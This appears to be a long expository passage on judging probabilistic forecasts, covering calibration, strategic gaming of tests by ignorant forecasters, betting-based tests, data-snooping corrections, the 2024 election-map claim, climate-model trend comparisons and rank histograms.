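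At a threshold of 5 per cent, the 2016 presidential forecasts of FiveThirtyEight and The New York Times both give a set containing Clinton and Trump. Those of The Huffington Post and the Princeton Election Consortium give a set containing only Clinton, so they were wrong because Trump won. Crane and Martin asked people who had praised FiveThirtyEight for picking the winners in 2008 and 2012, and then praised it again in 2016, "is it possible for the analysis to ever be incorrect?" Under Crane and Martin's rule it is possible, but only if the forecast gives some candidate a chance of 5 per cent or less.

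The two failed predictions were still valid, because the models behind them gave Trump only a 1 or 2 per cent chance. Validity guarantees few errors only if the model is sound. Crane and Martin therefore suggest considering several models and excluding a candidate only if every model gives that candidate a small chance. They imagine a poll of 1,000 people in which 475 support Clinton, 425 support Trump and 100 don't answer. In their simple model, ignoring the 100 gives Clinton a 57 per cent chance. Counting them all as Trump supporters gives Trump 56 per cent, and counting them all as Clinton supporters gives Clinton 68 per cent, so the poll can't exclude either candidate. The rule is very cautious here, because even if everyone answered, the model would exclude Trump at the 5 per cent threshold only if his share of the poll were below about 21 per cent.

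Another limitation appears when a forecast for the 2025 conclave splits the probability equally among the 133 electors, giving each a 0.75 per cent chance. With a threshold of 5 per cent, the prediction set is empty and certain to be wrong. Crane and Martin prove validity only for thresholds below the second-smallest positive probability in the forecast, which here is 0.75 per cent. Below that, the set contains all 133 names and can't be wrong. A tester could instead drop six names, the most whose combined probability stays under 5 per cent. But the forecast gives no basis for choosing which six, so the choice of refuting event is again arbitrary.

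### Why demanding bolder forecasts doesn't expose the ignorant

A tester might try to avoid all these choices by refusing any forecast that gives every outcome some chance. Forecasters would then have to declare something impossible and risk a strict refutation, but Olszewski and Sandroni show that this requirement doesn't deter a forecaster who knows nothing.

In their example, somebody will draw one ball from an urn containing balls of up to n colours. An expert who claims to know the contents must name at least one colour as impossible. He receives a reward u for taking part, but incurs a penalty d if the ball drawn is a colour he called impossible. An ignorant expert who always names red is certain to incur the penalty if every ball is red. But he can pick the colour at random, giving each a probability of 1/n. Whatever the urn holds, the chance that he named the colour drawn is then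 1/n, so his expected payoff is u − d/n.

With ten colours, a reward of £10 and a penalty of £80, an ignorant expert who calls one colour impossible can expect to gain £2. Raising the penalty to £120 would give him an expected loss of £2, but it would also deter an honest expert who knew that the urn held equal numbers of all ten colours. That expert must also call some colour impossible, and any choice has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong. Requiring experts to rule out several colours doesn't help. If they must exclude three of the ten, both experts face a 30 per cent chance of being refuted.

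More data doesn't help either. Suppose the expert's theory of wet and dry days must always rule out some future sequence, whatever the weather has been so far. He can divide the future into stretches of 10 days, 11 days, 12 days and so on, pick a sequence of wet and dry days at random for each stretch, and rule out only those sequences. The first has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the weather, the second 1 in 2,048, and the chance that any of them ever matches is less than 0.2 per cent. The theory is falsifiable in Popper's strict sense, but it will almost certainly never be refuted, even though the expert knows nothing about the weather.

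Olszewski and Sandroni conclude that falsifiability is useful for judging a given theory, or a theory from an expert who wants to know whether it is false. It can't be used to identify worthless theories when experts choose their theories strategically.

### Calibration without knowledge

Calibration might seem harder to fake. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) begins with a sequence of alternating dry days (0) and rainy days (1). The last column shows each forecaster's average Brier score.

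| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
| Constant forecast | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Perfect forecast | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cautious forecast | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

If the pattern continues, the constant forecast is perfectly calibrated, because it rains on half the days. The cautious forecast is far more useful, but it isn't perfectly calibrated, because it never rains when the forecast is 10 per cent and always rains when it is 90 per cent.

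The constant forecaster was calibrated only because half the days happened to be wet. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who chooses forecasts by a certain partly random method will almost certainly become calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does. The method uses only past weather and forecasts, so it requires no knowledge of meteorology.

The forecaster must choose forecasts partly at random. An opponent who controlled the weather and could predict each forecast could send rain whenever the forecast was below 50 per cent and keep the day dry otherwise, so every forecast would be at least 50 percentage points from the observed frequency. The opponent can't do this if they must choose the weather before the forecaster makes the day's random choice.

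In the proof, forecasting is a game between the forecaster and Nature over a fixed number of days. The forecaster may announce only the probabilities of rain 0, 1/k, 2/k, ..., 1, and the forecaster's loss is the calibration error, measured by the reliability part of the Brier score. Nature picks a sequence of wet and dry days, possibly at random.

Suppose first that the forecaster knows the odds Nature uses. Each day he can calculate the true probability of rain, given the weather so far, and announce the nearest permitted value. Over enough days the observed frequencies will be close to his forecasts, apart from a small rounding error. So for every random strategy Nature might use, the forecaster has a reply that keeps his expected loss small.

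The minimax theorem, a standard result about games in which one side's loss is the other's gain, then shows that the forecaster does not need that knowledge. If a player can keep the expected loss below some level whenever they know the opponent's odds, then a single random strategy can keep it below that level whatever the opponent does. The forecaster can therefore randomise in a way that keeps the expected calibration error small for every possible sequence of weather.

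Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem. Checking calibration separately on odd and even days would expose the constant forecast in the table, but that forecast would still pass if the weather alternated between two dry days and two wet ones. A check on days that follow two dry days would then expose it. But Foster and Vohra report a later theorem by Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra that a forecaster who randomises can eventually satisfy every check of this kind that a computer could carry out. The forecasts will match the past record on all of these checks, but they aren't guaranteed to be close to the true probabilities of what happens next.

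### Sandroni's theorem

In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni extended the result from calibration to every test that meets two conditions. The test must give a verdict after a fixed number of days, and it must have a high probability, such as 95 per cent, of passing a forecaster who reports the true probabilities. A forecaster who knows how the test works but knows nothing about the true probabilities can then randomise forecasts so as to pass with at least the same probability, whatever happens.

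For example, suppose a forecaster announces a 50 per cent chance of rain for a single day. If that is the true probability, a test that fails the forecast after one of the two results will fail a correct forecast half the time. To avoid this, the test must pass the forecast whether or not it rains, so anyone can pass by saying "50 per cent". For longer tests, the proof uses another game against Nature. A forecaster who knew Nature's odds could pass with 95 per cent probability by reporting them. By the minimax theorem, a forecaster who doesn't know them can again do as well with a random strategy.

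Gillies's rule, applied at the 5 per cent level to a fixed number of days, is a test of this type. Keeping the test secret doesn't help if the forecaster knows which tests are possible, because choosing at random among tests that accept the true probabilities is itself a test of this type. A proper scoring rule can't solve this problem either, because the best achievable score depends on the true probabilities, which are unknown. A Brier score of 0.25 is the best anyone can expect if each day's weather is like the toss of a fair coin, but it is very poor if wet and dry days alternate.

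These theorems apply to forecasters who deliberately game a test by randomising their forecasts. A few upsets will still expose an overconfident forecaster who keeps saying 99 per cent when the true chance is 72 per cent. But the theorems show that if a forecaster might have designed the forecasts to pass a test, passing it is weak evidence of knowledge on its own.

### Ways to expose an ignorant forecaster

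The tester can compare rival forecasters. Foster and Vohra describe a test by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein that is essentially a likelihood ratio between two forecasters. If one of them knows the true probabilities, the test can identify that forecaster within a fixed time with any desired reliability. Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed checking whether each forecaster is calibrated on the days when a rival gave a particular forecast. In the example of alternating weather, the constant forecaster gives a 50 per cent chance of rain on the days when the perfect forecaster gives 100 per cent. It rains on all of those days, so the constant forecaster fails.

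Comparison works because an ignorant forecaster can't foresee what the informed one will say. But if he knows his rival's method and the standard of comparison, he effectively knows the test, and Sandroni's theorem applies again. Comparison also requires that at least one forecaster know the truth. Olszewski and Sandroni proved in 2009 that forecasters who all lack this knowledge can independently produce false forecasts that pass a test designed to select one who has it, however events turn out. So beating a rival, as FiveThirtyEight did in 2016, doesn't show that a forecast is right.

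Limits on computation can make some tests hard for an ignorant forecaster to pass. The game in the calibration proof grows so quickly that with ten days and 11 permitted forecasts, the forecaster has 11¹⁰²³ possible strategies, a number with more than a thousand digits. Much simpler methods can achieve calibration, but Lance Fortnow and Vohra constructed a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, which nobody knows how to do efficiently on an ordinary computer. The test treats the sequence of wet and dry days as a number followed by its factors, and fails forecasters who gave a low probability to a correct factorisation when one appears. Weather services can't use this test because real weather doesn't encode factorisations, but it shows that gaming a test can be infeasible in principle.

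A tester with no deadline can also separate informed experts from ignorant ones by imposing a suitable penalty for theories that fit the data badly. Olszewski and Sandroni prove, under a technical condition, that payments for theories that fit well can't do this, because an ignorant expert will accept any such contract that an informed one would.

Their contract uses Popper's swans. Suppose the tester pays the expert 5 pence for any theory about the colours of future swans. She then picks a number m large enough that, under the theory, there is at most a 1 per cent chance that the first swans will be a run of at least m white ones, followed by one of another colour. If the theory gives each swan a 90 per cent chance of being white, m is 44. The expert owes her £1 if this happens.

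An informed expert expects to gain at least 4 pence. An ignorant expert can pick a theory at random, but however he picks, there is some number of swans that has at least a 95 per cent chance of exceeding his theory's m. If that many white swans appear and then a black one, he has at least a 95 per cent chance of owing £1, so his expected loss is at least 90 pence. An ignorant expert who judges contracts by their worst case will therefore refuse this one, though he would accept the urn contract.

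Olszewski and Sandroni acknowledge that the ignorant expert loses only after a long run of white swans. If the fifth swan is black, nobody whose m is above four will ever pay. An ignorant expert who thinks such a long run unlikely might therefore take the 5 pence too. They cite a more complicated contract under which the ignorant expert loses in many more possible histories, but the wait can still be extremely long.

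### Testing by betting

The statistician Glenn Shafer, who developed the approach with Vladimir Vovk, uses bets to measure the evidence against a forecaster, rather than giving a verdict of "refuted". In Shafer (2021), *Testing by betting*, a sceptic starts with £1, usually imaginary, and bets against the forecaster at prices set by the forecaster's probabilities, never risking more than they have. The betting score is the factor by which the sceptic multiplies the original £1, and a large score is evidence against the forecaster. Shafer suggests that a factor of 5 might merit attention, while 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive.

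Suppose a forecaster gives rain a 10 per cent chance every day, and a sceptic suspects that the true chance is 30 per cent. At the forecaster's odds, a ticket that pays £1 if it rains costs 10 pence, and one that pays £1 if it stays dry costs 90 pence. Each day the sceptic spends 30 per cent of their money on rain tickets and 70 per cent on dry ones. Rain multiplies the money by 0.30 ÷ 0.10, or 3, and a dry day multiplies it by 0.70 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.78. These factors are likelihood ratios, as in B's bet against A.

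| Day | Weather | Sceptic's money at the end of the day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | £0.78 |
| 2 | Rain | £2.33 |
| 3 | Dry | £1.81 |
| 4 | Dry | £1.41 |
| 5 | Rain | £4.23 |
| 6 | Rain | £12.70 |

If the forecaster's 10 per cent is correct, the bets are fair and the sceptic's money stays at £1 on average. By Ville's inequality, published in 1939, the chance that it ever reaches £20 is then at most 1 in 20. If the chance were higher, the sceptic could stop on reaching £20 and come out ahead on average, which is impossible with fair bets. By the same reasoning, a correct forecaster has at most about an 8 per cent chance of ever losing as badly as in the table. But if the true chance of rain is 30 per cent, the sceptic's money typically grows by about 17 per cent a day and passes £100 after roughly a month.

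Cournot's principle and Gillies's rule correspond to all-or-nothing bets. The sceptic pays £1 for a ticket that returns £20 if an event with a 5 per cent probability occurs, and nothing otherwise. In such a bet the sceptic must name the event in advance, which deals with the objection that some improbable event always happens. The sceptic must also count every stake. Someone who makes 20 separate £1 bets of this kind and wins one has only recovered the £20 staked, for a score of 1.

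A betting test also lets the sceptic check the score every day and stop at any time. An ordinary test's error rate is no longer guaranteed if the tester keeps checking the results. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) simulated 10,000 runs of 200 fair coin tosses. An ordinary test with a nominal error rate of 5 per cent, applied after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses, wrongly rejected the hypothesis that the coin was fair in 16.5 per cent of runs. A betting test that could stop at any point wrongly rejected it in 3.1 per cent.

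Different bets against the same forecasts produce different scores. Greenland (2021), in *There are natural scores*, objects that researchers need a reason, based on the aims of their study, for choosing one score from countless mathematical possibilities. A poor score may also mean only that the sceptic bet badly. Sandroni's theorem also applies to betting, because a known betting strategy with a deadline is a test that reliably passes the true probabilities. A forecaster who learns that the sceptic will bet as if the chance of rain were 30 per cent can announce 30 per cent, and the sceptic will win nothing. Betting, like comparing rivals, works best when the forecaster can't anticipate the other side.

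Economists have begun to use betting tests on real forecasts. In *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026) tested nine models' monthly inflation forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. They bet on the PIT values, which should be spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the forecasts are calibrated. Each bet is based on the earlier values, so if too many outcomes have landed in the tails of the forecast distributions, for instance, the next bet puts more money on the tails. For forecasts one month ahead, they reject calibration once the stake has grown a hundredfold, which has at most a 1 per cent chance of happening if the model is calibrated.

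Simple models, such as one that centres its forecast on the latest inflation rate, were generally well calibrated. Bayesian vector autoregressions, which are more elaborate and forecast inflation jointly with other economic series, tended to be overconfident. They failed mostly in periods of upheaval, such as the global financial crisis in the United States and the surge in euro-area inflation after the pandemic. Tests on the whole record often missed these episodes, partly because forecasts that are too low in one period can cancel out forecasts that are too high in a later one.

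Longer-range forecasts are harder to test because they overlap. By the time January's 12-month forecast comes due, the forecaster has issued 11 more. Grob and colleagues therefore run 12 separate series of bets, each using every twelfth forecast, and average the highest amount each has reached. To keep the same 1 per cent risk of a false rejection, that average must reach about 675 times the stake instead of 100.

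Forecasts of rare outcomes are also difficult to test. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) finds that when two forecasters who publish ranges compete, the effective sample size is the number of times the outcome falls outside at least one range. If both publish the same well-calibrated 98 per cent range for monthly inflation, the outcome should fall outside it only about twice in eight years. A forecaster could therefore misjudge the size of extreme events for many years before a sceptic had won enough money to show it.

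## Why a large set of forecasts nearly always contains one that matched

Journalists and investors often wait for a crash or an upset and then look for somebody who predicted it. If enough people made forecasts, they will nearly always find someone, even if none of the forecasters had any skill. A sceptic who bets against a forecaster, by contrast, chooses that forecaster before anyone knows the outcome.

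### The chance of at least one match

Suppose each of N forecasts has a probability p of matching the outcome, and the forecasts are independent of one another. Each misses with probability 1 − p, so they all miss with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance that at least one matches is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Someone who tosses a coin each week to predict whether share prices will rise or fall has a 1 in 1,024 chance of making ten correct predictions in a row. The table shows what happens when many people do this.

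| Number of guessers | Chance of at least one perfect record | Average number of perfect records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 100 | 9% | 0.1 |
| 1,024 | 63% | 1 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 4.9 |

These figures assume that everyone tosses a separate coin. If 1,024 people all copied the same coin-tosser, they would share one record, and the chance that it was perfect would still be 1 in 1,024. If each person instead predicted a different one of the 1,024 possible sequences of rises and falls, one of them would be certain to have a perfect record. Real forecasters read the same news and watch one another, so they tend to be right at the same time.

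A well-known fraud guarantees a match by covering every possible sequence of outcomes. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, calls it the newsletter scam. In a version with 10,240 names, the swindler tells half of them that the market will rise next week and the other half that it will fall. The following week, the swindler writes only to the 5,120 people who got the correct prediction, again telling half of them to expect a rise and the other half a fall. After ten weeks and 20,460 letters, ten people have seen ten correct predictions in a row and may be willing to pay for the eleventh, though the swindler knows nothing about the market.

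### How much a perfect record is worth

Finding one perfect record in a large crowd is no evidence that the crowd includes a skilled forecaster. The record is still some evidence that the person who has it is skilled, because a skilled forecaster is more likely than a guesser to get one.

Suppose that 1 per cent of the 1,024 forecasters, or about ten people, are right 70 per cent of the time and that the rest are guessing. A skilled forecaster has a 2.8 per cent chance of making ten correct calls (0.7 multiplied by itself ten times). We would expect about 0.29 perfect records from the skilled group and about 0.99 from the guessers. A forecaster with a perfect record therefore has about a 23 per cent chance of being skilled (0.29 ÷ (0.29 + 0.99)).

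The perfect record has raised the chance that its owner is skilled from 1 to 23 per cent, but luck is still the more likely explanation. The owner's chance of getting the next call right is only about 55 per cent. If ten times as many forecasters in the same crowd were skilled, a perfect record would mean a 76 per cent chance of skill. The size of the crowd doesn't affect these percentages if the share of skilled forecasters stays the same.

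New forecasts are the best way to separate skill from luck, even if some turn out wrong. If the forecaster with the perfect record gets at least seven of the next ten right, the chance that they are skilled rises from 23 to about 52 per cent. This works only if one success doesn't help cause the next. Denrell (2013) warns in *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* that in business it often does, because a firm that had a lucky year starts the next one with an advantage.

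### Why poor forecasters can make the most impressive calls

A correct forecast of an extreme event can even be evidence of poor judgement. People who overreact to the signals they receive are more likely to make extreme forecasts, according to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang, two business-school professors, reached this conclusion from a mathematical model of forecasting and, in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), checked it against two laboratory experiments and the forecasts of professional economists.

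Suppose inflation averages 2 per cent, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and every forecaster sees an early indicator whose error has the same standard deviation. If inflation and the error both follow bell curves, the best forecast is halfway between 2 per cent and the indicator. A careful forecaster reports that figure, while an excitable one reports the indicator itself. Inflation above 4 per cent, which happens about 2.3 per cent of the time, counts as extreme.

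| | Careful forecaster | Excitable forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes correctly called | 6% | 64% |
| Extreme calls that are false alarms | 39% | 82% |
| Average squared error | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The excitable forecaster has twice the average squared error of the other type but is about ten times as likely to correctly predict an extreme outcome. If the two types are equally common, there is about a 91 per cent chance that someone who has just correctly predicted a burst of inflation is excitable.

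Denrell and Fang examined three years of quarterly interest rate and inflation forecasts from a Wall Street Journal survey. According to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, they found that economists who had won by going against the consensus were the worst forecasters over the whole period. Denrell reports that the analyst with the most accurate extreme forecasts had by far the worst record.

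A reviewer at Daily Speculations, a blog about markets, criticized the study for using data only from mid-2002 to mid-2005. The criticism is fair because three years of quarterly figures provide only about a dozen outcomes for each quantity, however many economists forecast them, so a few unusual quarters could produce much of the pattern. The survey evidence is therefore modest, but the reasoning about overreaction doesn't depend on it.

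Some correct extreme forecasts may be more than flukes, and neither the model nor the survey rules this out. To judge whether a forecaster was skilled or lucky, a reader needs to count the false alarms as well as the hits. The excitable forecaster's information is as good as the careful one's, and anyone who knew about the exaggeration could correct for it by moving each forecast halfway back to 2 per cent.

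### Correcting for the search

Researchers face the same problem when they try hundreds of forecasting models on one set of data and report the best. White calls this data snooping. An ordinary significance test gives the probability that a single model with no real advantage would have done as well as the reported one. White's "reality check" estimates the probability that the best of all the models tried would have done that well if none had any advantage.

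The method begins with a benchmark, such as buying shares and holding them. For each model and each period, the researcher calculates how much better the model did than the benchmark, perhaps by comparing squared errors or log scores. If d̄ₖ is model k's average advantage over n periods, the test statistic is

V = the largest value of √n × d̄ₖ among all the models.

The models' results are usually correlated, so no simple formula gives the distribution of V. White estimates it by repeatedly reshuffling the data:

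1. Draw a new history of n periods at random from the real one, allowing repeats. Draw the periods in blocks, so that events which followed one another usually stay together.
2. Recalculate every model's average advantage using the same drawn periods, then subtract the average it had in the real data. The subtraction removes any real advantage, leaving only chance variation.
3. Multiply each difference by √n and record the largest.
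4. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of artificial histories in which the recorded figure is at least as large as V.

Suppose the best trading rule looks impressive, but the luckiest rule does at least as well in 40 per cent of the artificial histories. The researcher then has no good reason to think that the best rule beats the benchmark.

Using the same periods for every model preserves the correlations between the models. The Bonferroni correction is cruder and multiplies the ordinary p-value by the number of models. This is too severe when the models are similar, because the best of a thousand near-copies of one trading rule is only slightly more likely to do well by luck than a single copy. White's method takes the correlations into account, so it makes a smaller correction when the models are similar.

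White's method needs a fairly long record, but we can make the same correction directly for the coin-tossers. If we choose one of them beforehand, the probability of five correct calls in a row is 3.1 per cent, below the usual 5 per cent threshold. If we pick the best of 1,024 afterwards, the probability of ten in a row is 63 per cent. It takes 15 in a row to bring that probability below 5 per cent.

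*The White Reality Check and Some of Its Recent Extensions* (Corradi and Swanson, 2011) reviews later versions of the test, including some that allow for errors in estimating the models. All these corrections require knowing what the researcher searched. White points out that allowing for other people's data snooping requires their results too. When a trading rule became popular because it happened to fit past prices, nobody has a list of all the rules that investors tried and abandoned. The victims of the newsletter scam have the same difficulty, because they never see the letters that were wrong.

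### The map that matched in 2024

Election forecasters simulate a very large number of possible results, and one of these matched the American presidential election of 2024. Donald Trump won all seven swing states and beat Kamala Harris by 312 electoral votes to 226. Nate Silver then pointed out in *The model exactly predicted the most likely election map* (2024) that this map had occurred most often in his simulations.

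At least one simulation was almost certain to match the outcome. Seven states with two possible winners each have 128 possible combinations of results. In *The 128 paths to the White House*, Silver described a run of 70,000 simulations that September in which the most common combination came up 15,273 times and the rarest only twice. Every combination appeared at least twice, so Silver could have found a matching simulation whatever the seven states did. The forecast deserves credit only for how often the matching combination appeared.

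In the final forecast, Trump swept the seven states in 20 per cent of simulations and Harris in 14 per cent. These figures are high because, in Silver's model, polls in different states tend to be wrong in the same direction. The table compares them with forecasts that treat the states as independent.

| Forecast | Trump wins all seven | Harris wins all seven | Some other result |
|---|---|---|---|
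| Silver's model | 20% | 14% | 66% |
| Independent, 50% for Trump in each state | 0.8% | 0.8% | 98.4% |
| Independent, 60% for Trump in each state | 2.8% | 0.2% | 97.0% |
| Independent, 79.5% for Trump in each state | 20% | 0.002% | 80% |

Silver's model gave the Trump sweep a 20 per cent chance, about 26 times the chance from seven coin tosses and about seven times the chance from the forecast that treated the states as independent and gave Trump 60 per cent in each. A forecast that treated the states as independent could match Silver's 20 per cent only by making Trump a strong favourite in every state, which would have left Harris with almost no chance of a sweep.

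This was a real test because a typical split of the states between the candidates would have favoured independent coin tosses over Silver's model by about 1.5 to 1. The model gave the 126 possible splits a combined 66 per cent, an average of about 0.5 per cent each, while the coin tosses gave each of them 0.8 per cent.

The polling errors also fit the assumption of shared mistakes. Before the vote, Good Morning America's *Trump and Harris are both a normal polling error away from a blowout* explained that Harris would win all seven swing states if the polls overestimated Trump's margin by four points everywhere. The polls instead underestimated Trump, missing the margin by an average of 2.2 points in the swing states, according to 538's *2024 polls were accurate but still underestimated Trump* (2024). He led the polls in only five of the seven, but the races were so close that, with a small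 shared error, he won them all.

Ignoring correlated errors can badly distort a forecast. In the Princeton Election Consortium's *Looking ahead*, written as the 2016 results came in, Sam Wang admitted that he had underestimated the correlated error by a factor of five. As a rough guide, if this error were the only source of uncertainty in a forecast that gave Hillary Clinton a 99 per cent chance of winning, making it five times as large would reduce her chance to about 68 per cent, close to the 72 per cent that FiveThirtyEight gave her.

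The 2024 result does much less to support Silver's headline forecast that the race was almost exactly even. A Harris sweep of the swing states would have supported the modelled correlations nearly as well, because the model gave it a 14 per cent chance. A forecaster who used the same correlations but expected the polls to underestimate Trump would have given him higher chances of both winning and sweeping the swing states, and so would have scored better than Silver on both. The same map can also accompany different odds. In September, Mediaite's *Nate Silver’s Latest Forecast Has Trump Winning Every Single Swing State* reported the same 312–226 split from Silver's model when it gave Harris only a 36 per cent chance.

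"Exactly predicted" also suggests that the result was more likely than the forecast showed. The most likely total was 312 electoral votes for Trump, but he finished with exactly that number in only 6 per cent of simulations. He won more in 16 per cent, often because he won all seven swing states and had an upset win elsewhere. When he won all seven, he had a 22 per cent chance of also winning New Mexico and a 21 per cent chance of winning Minnesota.

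### Rejecting an ensemble because its average missed

People who credit an ensemble because one member matched are ignoring all the other members. It is also a mistake to reject an ensemble merely because its average didn't match. A long dispute about tropical temperatures illustrates both errors.

Climate models predict that the tropical troposphere, roughly the lowest 16 kilometres of the atmosphere there, will warm faster than the surface. In a paper published in December 2007, David Douglass, John Christy, Benjamin Pearson and Fred Singer compared models with satellite and balloon measurements and concluded that the two "disagree to a statistically significant extent". RealClimate's *Tropical tropospheric trends* (2007) replied that earlier papers by some of the same people had trusted the measurements too much and neglected the statistics of short trends. Santer, Thorne and colleagues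 gave a fuller answer in *Consistency of modelled and observed temperature trends in the tropical troposphere* (2008).

Douglass and his co-authors divided the gap between the models' average trend and the observed trend by the standard error of the models' average. The 19 models' trends in the lower troposphere had a standard deviation of 0.092 degrees a decade, so the standard error is 0.092 ÷ √19, or about 0.021. This measures how precisely the models' average is known, not how far a single real trend might be from it.

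Rolling a die shows the problem. The average of 100 rolls will be close to 3.5, with a standard error of about 0.17. If the next roll is a 5, it is nearly nine standard errors from 3.5, and by the reasoning in the 2007 paper, we would conclude that it came from a different die. We would conclude this whatever number came up, since even a 3 or a 4 is almost three standard errors away.

The real climate has also produced only one sequence of El Niño and La Niña events, which warm and cool the tropics for months at a time. A warm spell near the end of a short record makes the trend steeper, and a cool one makes it flatter. Santer and colleagues allowed for this uncertainty in the observed trend when they recalculated the test for 1979 to 1999, using satellite records from Remote Sensing Systems (RSS) and the University of Alabama in Huntsville (UAH). A ratio above about 2 would normally count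 as a significant disagreement.

| Lower tropical troposphere, 1979–1999 | RSS | UAH |
|---|---|---|
| Observed trend (°C a decade) | 0.166 | 0.060 |
| Gap from the models' average of 0.215 | 0.049 | 0.155 |
| Gap ÷ uncertainty in the models' average alone | 2.25 | 7.16 |
| Gap ÷ uncertainty in both trends | 0.37 | 1.11 |

Santer and colleagues also applied the 2007 test to artificial temperature records, all generated by the same random process. They treated each record in turn as the "observations" and the others as the "models". A sound test should have given a significant difference about 5 per cent of the time. The 2007 test gave one 65 per cent of the time with 19 records and 84 per cent of the time with 100, because adding records shrinks the standard error of their average. The corrected test came within one or two percentage points of the expected rate.

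The same data show why one matching run proves little. Five runs of a Japanese climate model differed only in their starting conditions. Their trends were 0.042, 0.277, 0.348, 0.362 and 0.371 degrees a decade. The lowest is close to the UAH trend of 0.060, but the other four are more than four times that trend. The full collection contained 49 runs from 19 models. If each run had an independent 5 per cent chance of coming close to the observed trend, there would be a 92 per cent chance that at least one did.

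Santer and colleagues found that 47 of the 49 simulated trends lay within the margin of error around the RSS trend. This rebuts the claim that the models were inconsistent with the data, but it isn't strong evidence that they were right. The margin ran from about −0.10 to 0.43 degrees a decade, so a model that simulated anything from slight cooling to rapid warming would have fallen within it.

A stricter comparison subtracts the tropospheric temperature from the surface temperature, which removes much of the variation that El Niño causes in both. The result depended on the satellite record. With RSS data, at most one of the 49 runs differed significantly from the observations. With UAH data, 15 to 43 did, depending on which surface record Santer and colleagues used, and the models' average failed even the corrected test. Their *Fact Sheet for “Consistency of Modelled and Observed Temperature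 Trends”* (2008) acknowledges that measurement uncertainties may never disappear, partly because the instruments were designed for weather forecasting.

### The rank histogram

A better test of an ensemble uses all its members and many separate forecasts. For each forecast, the tester sorts the members from lowest to highest and notes where the outcome falls among them. With nine members, the outcome can fall in ten positions: below them all, in one of the eight gaps between them, or above them all. If the outcome behaves like one more draw from the same distribution as the members, it has a 10 per cent chance of falling in each position.

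A rank histogram shows how often the observation falls in each position among the sorted ensemble forecasts. It is the ensemble version of a histogram of probability integral transform values, and its humps, U shapes and slopes mean the same things. Over 200 independent days, each of the ten positions should come up about 20 times, but counts from 12 to 28 would not be unusual.

This test doesn't reward an ensemble for having one member close to the outcome or penalise it merely because its average missed. It also requires the outcome to fall outside the ensemble's range at a certain rate, which is 20 per cent of the time for a reliable nine-member ensemble and about 4 per cent for a 50-member one.

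A flat histogram does not guarantee a good ensemble, because faults can cancel out, as they did for Hamill's forecaster. *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001) gives that example and also shows that a U shape, usually a sign of too little spread, can come from a bias that changes with conditions. Suppose an ensemble has the right spread but is three degrees too cold in winter and three degrees too warm in summer. Outcomes will fall mostly in the top ranks in winter and the bottom ranks in summer, producing a U over the whole year. Widening the ensemble would flatten the histogram without correcting either bias, so the tester should draw a separate histogram for each season.

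Hamill's paper adds that the histogram can be flat for each place separately even if the ensemble misrepresents how places vary together. An election model that treated the swing states as independent could greatly underestimate the chance of a sweep, yet its histogram for the margin in each state might be flat over many elections. A histogram of the average margin across the seven states would be more likely to reveal the problem.

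Dependence between forecasts also makes a rank histogram harder to interpret. Hamill recommends testing for flatness only with cases far enough apart in time and space to count as independent. *Rank Histograms and Correlations* (2010), which examined temperature and wind forecasts for 90 American weather stations, found that correlations over time and between ensemble members both affect the histogram's shape, so even a reliable ensemble can produce a histogram that isn't flat.

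Errors in the observations can also make a good ensemble look bad. RealClimate's *Koonin's Temperature of the LOL Stratosphere* (2026) describes a graph that the physicist Steve Koonin used to argue that climate models misrepresent how the atmosphere warms. The graph showed the tropical lower stratosphere, the layer above the troposphere, warming by about 0.27 degrees a decade. Satellite records put the trend within 0.1 degrees of zero, in line with the models. Christy confirmed that the graph's data were wrong.

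A trend lasting several decades provides only one outcome to rank, which is too few for a useful histogram. *Tropical Tropospheric Temperature Trends, 1979-2025* (Spencer, 2026) reports that all 39 climate models compared warmed the tropical troposphere faster than the satellite, balloon and reanalysis records did. Spencer produces the UAH satellite record with Christy. If the real trend were one more draw from the same distribution as the models' trends, it would have a 1 in 40 chance of being the lowest.

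The 39 misses are moderate evidence that the models warm this part of the atmosphere too quickly. El Niño is a weaker explanation than it was in 2008, because the trend is less uncertain over a longer record. If the year-to-year variation stayed the same, a 47-year trend would be about 70 per cent less uncertain than a 21-year one. But Spencer blames the way models handle tropical thunderstorms, and one shared fault like that could explain all 39 misses.

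The latest models reproduce the broad pattern of temperature change in the atmosphere. RealClimate reports a new comparison by Santer and colleagues. Both the models and the satellites show the troposphere warming and most of the stratosphere cooling, by more than the models produce through natural variability alone. Models can reproduce that pattern and still overestimate warming in the tropical troposphere.

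## How readers turn a probability into a definite claim

A scoring rule evaluates the probabilities a forecaster stated, but readers act on what they think the forecaster meant. Many turn a probability into a firm statement about what will happen, in several ways. Psychologists and political scientists have studied these misreadings mainly with forecasts of the weather, elections and the cost of building projects.

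### A 30 per cent chance of rain

American forecasters have given the public rain probabilities since 1965. The number is the chance of measurable rain at any one point in the forecast area during a stated period, so a 30 per cent forecast for a town means that each street has a 30 per cent chance of getting wet.

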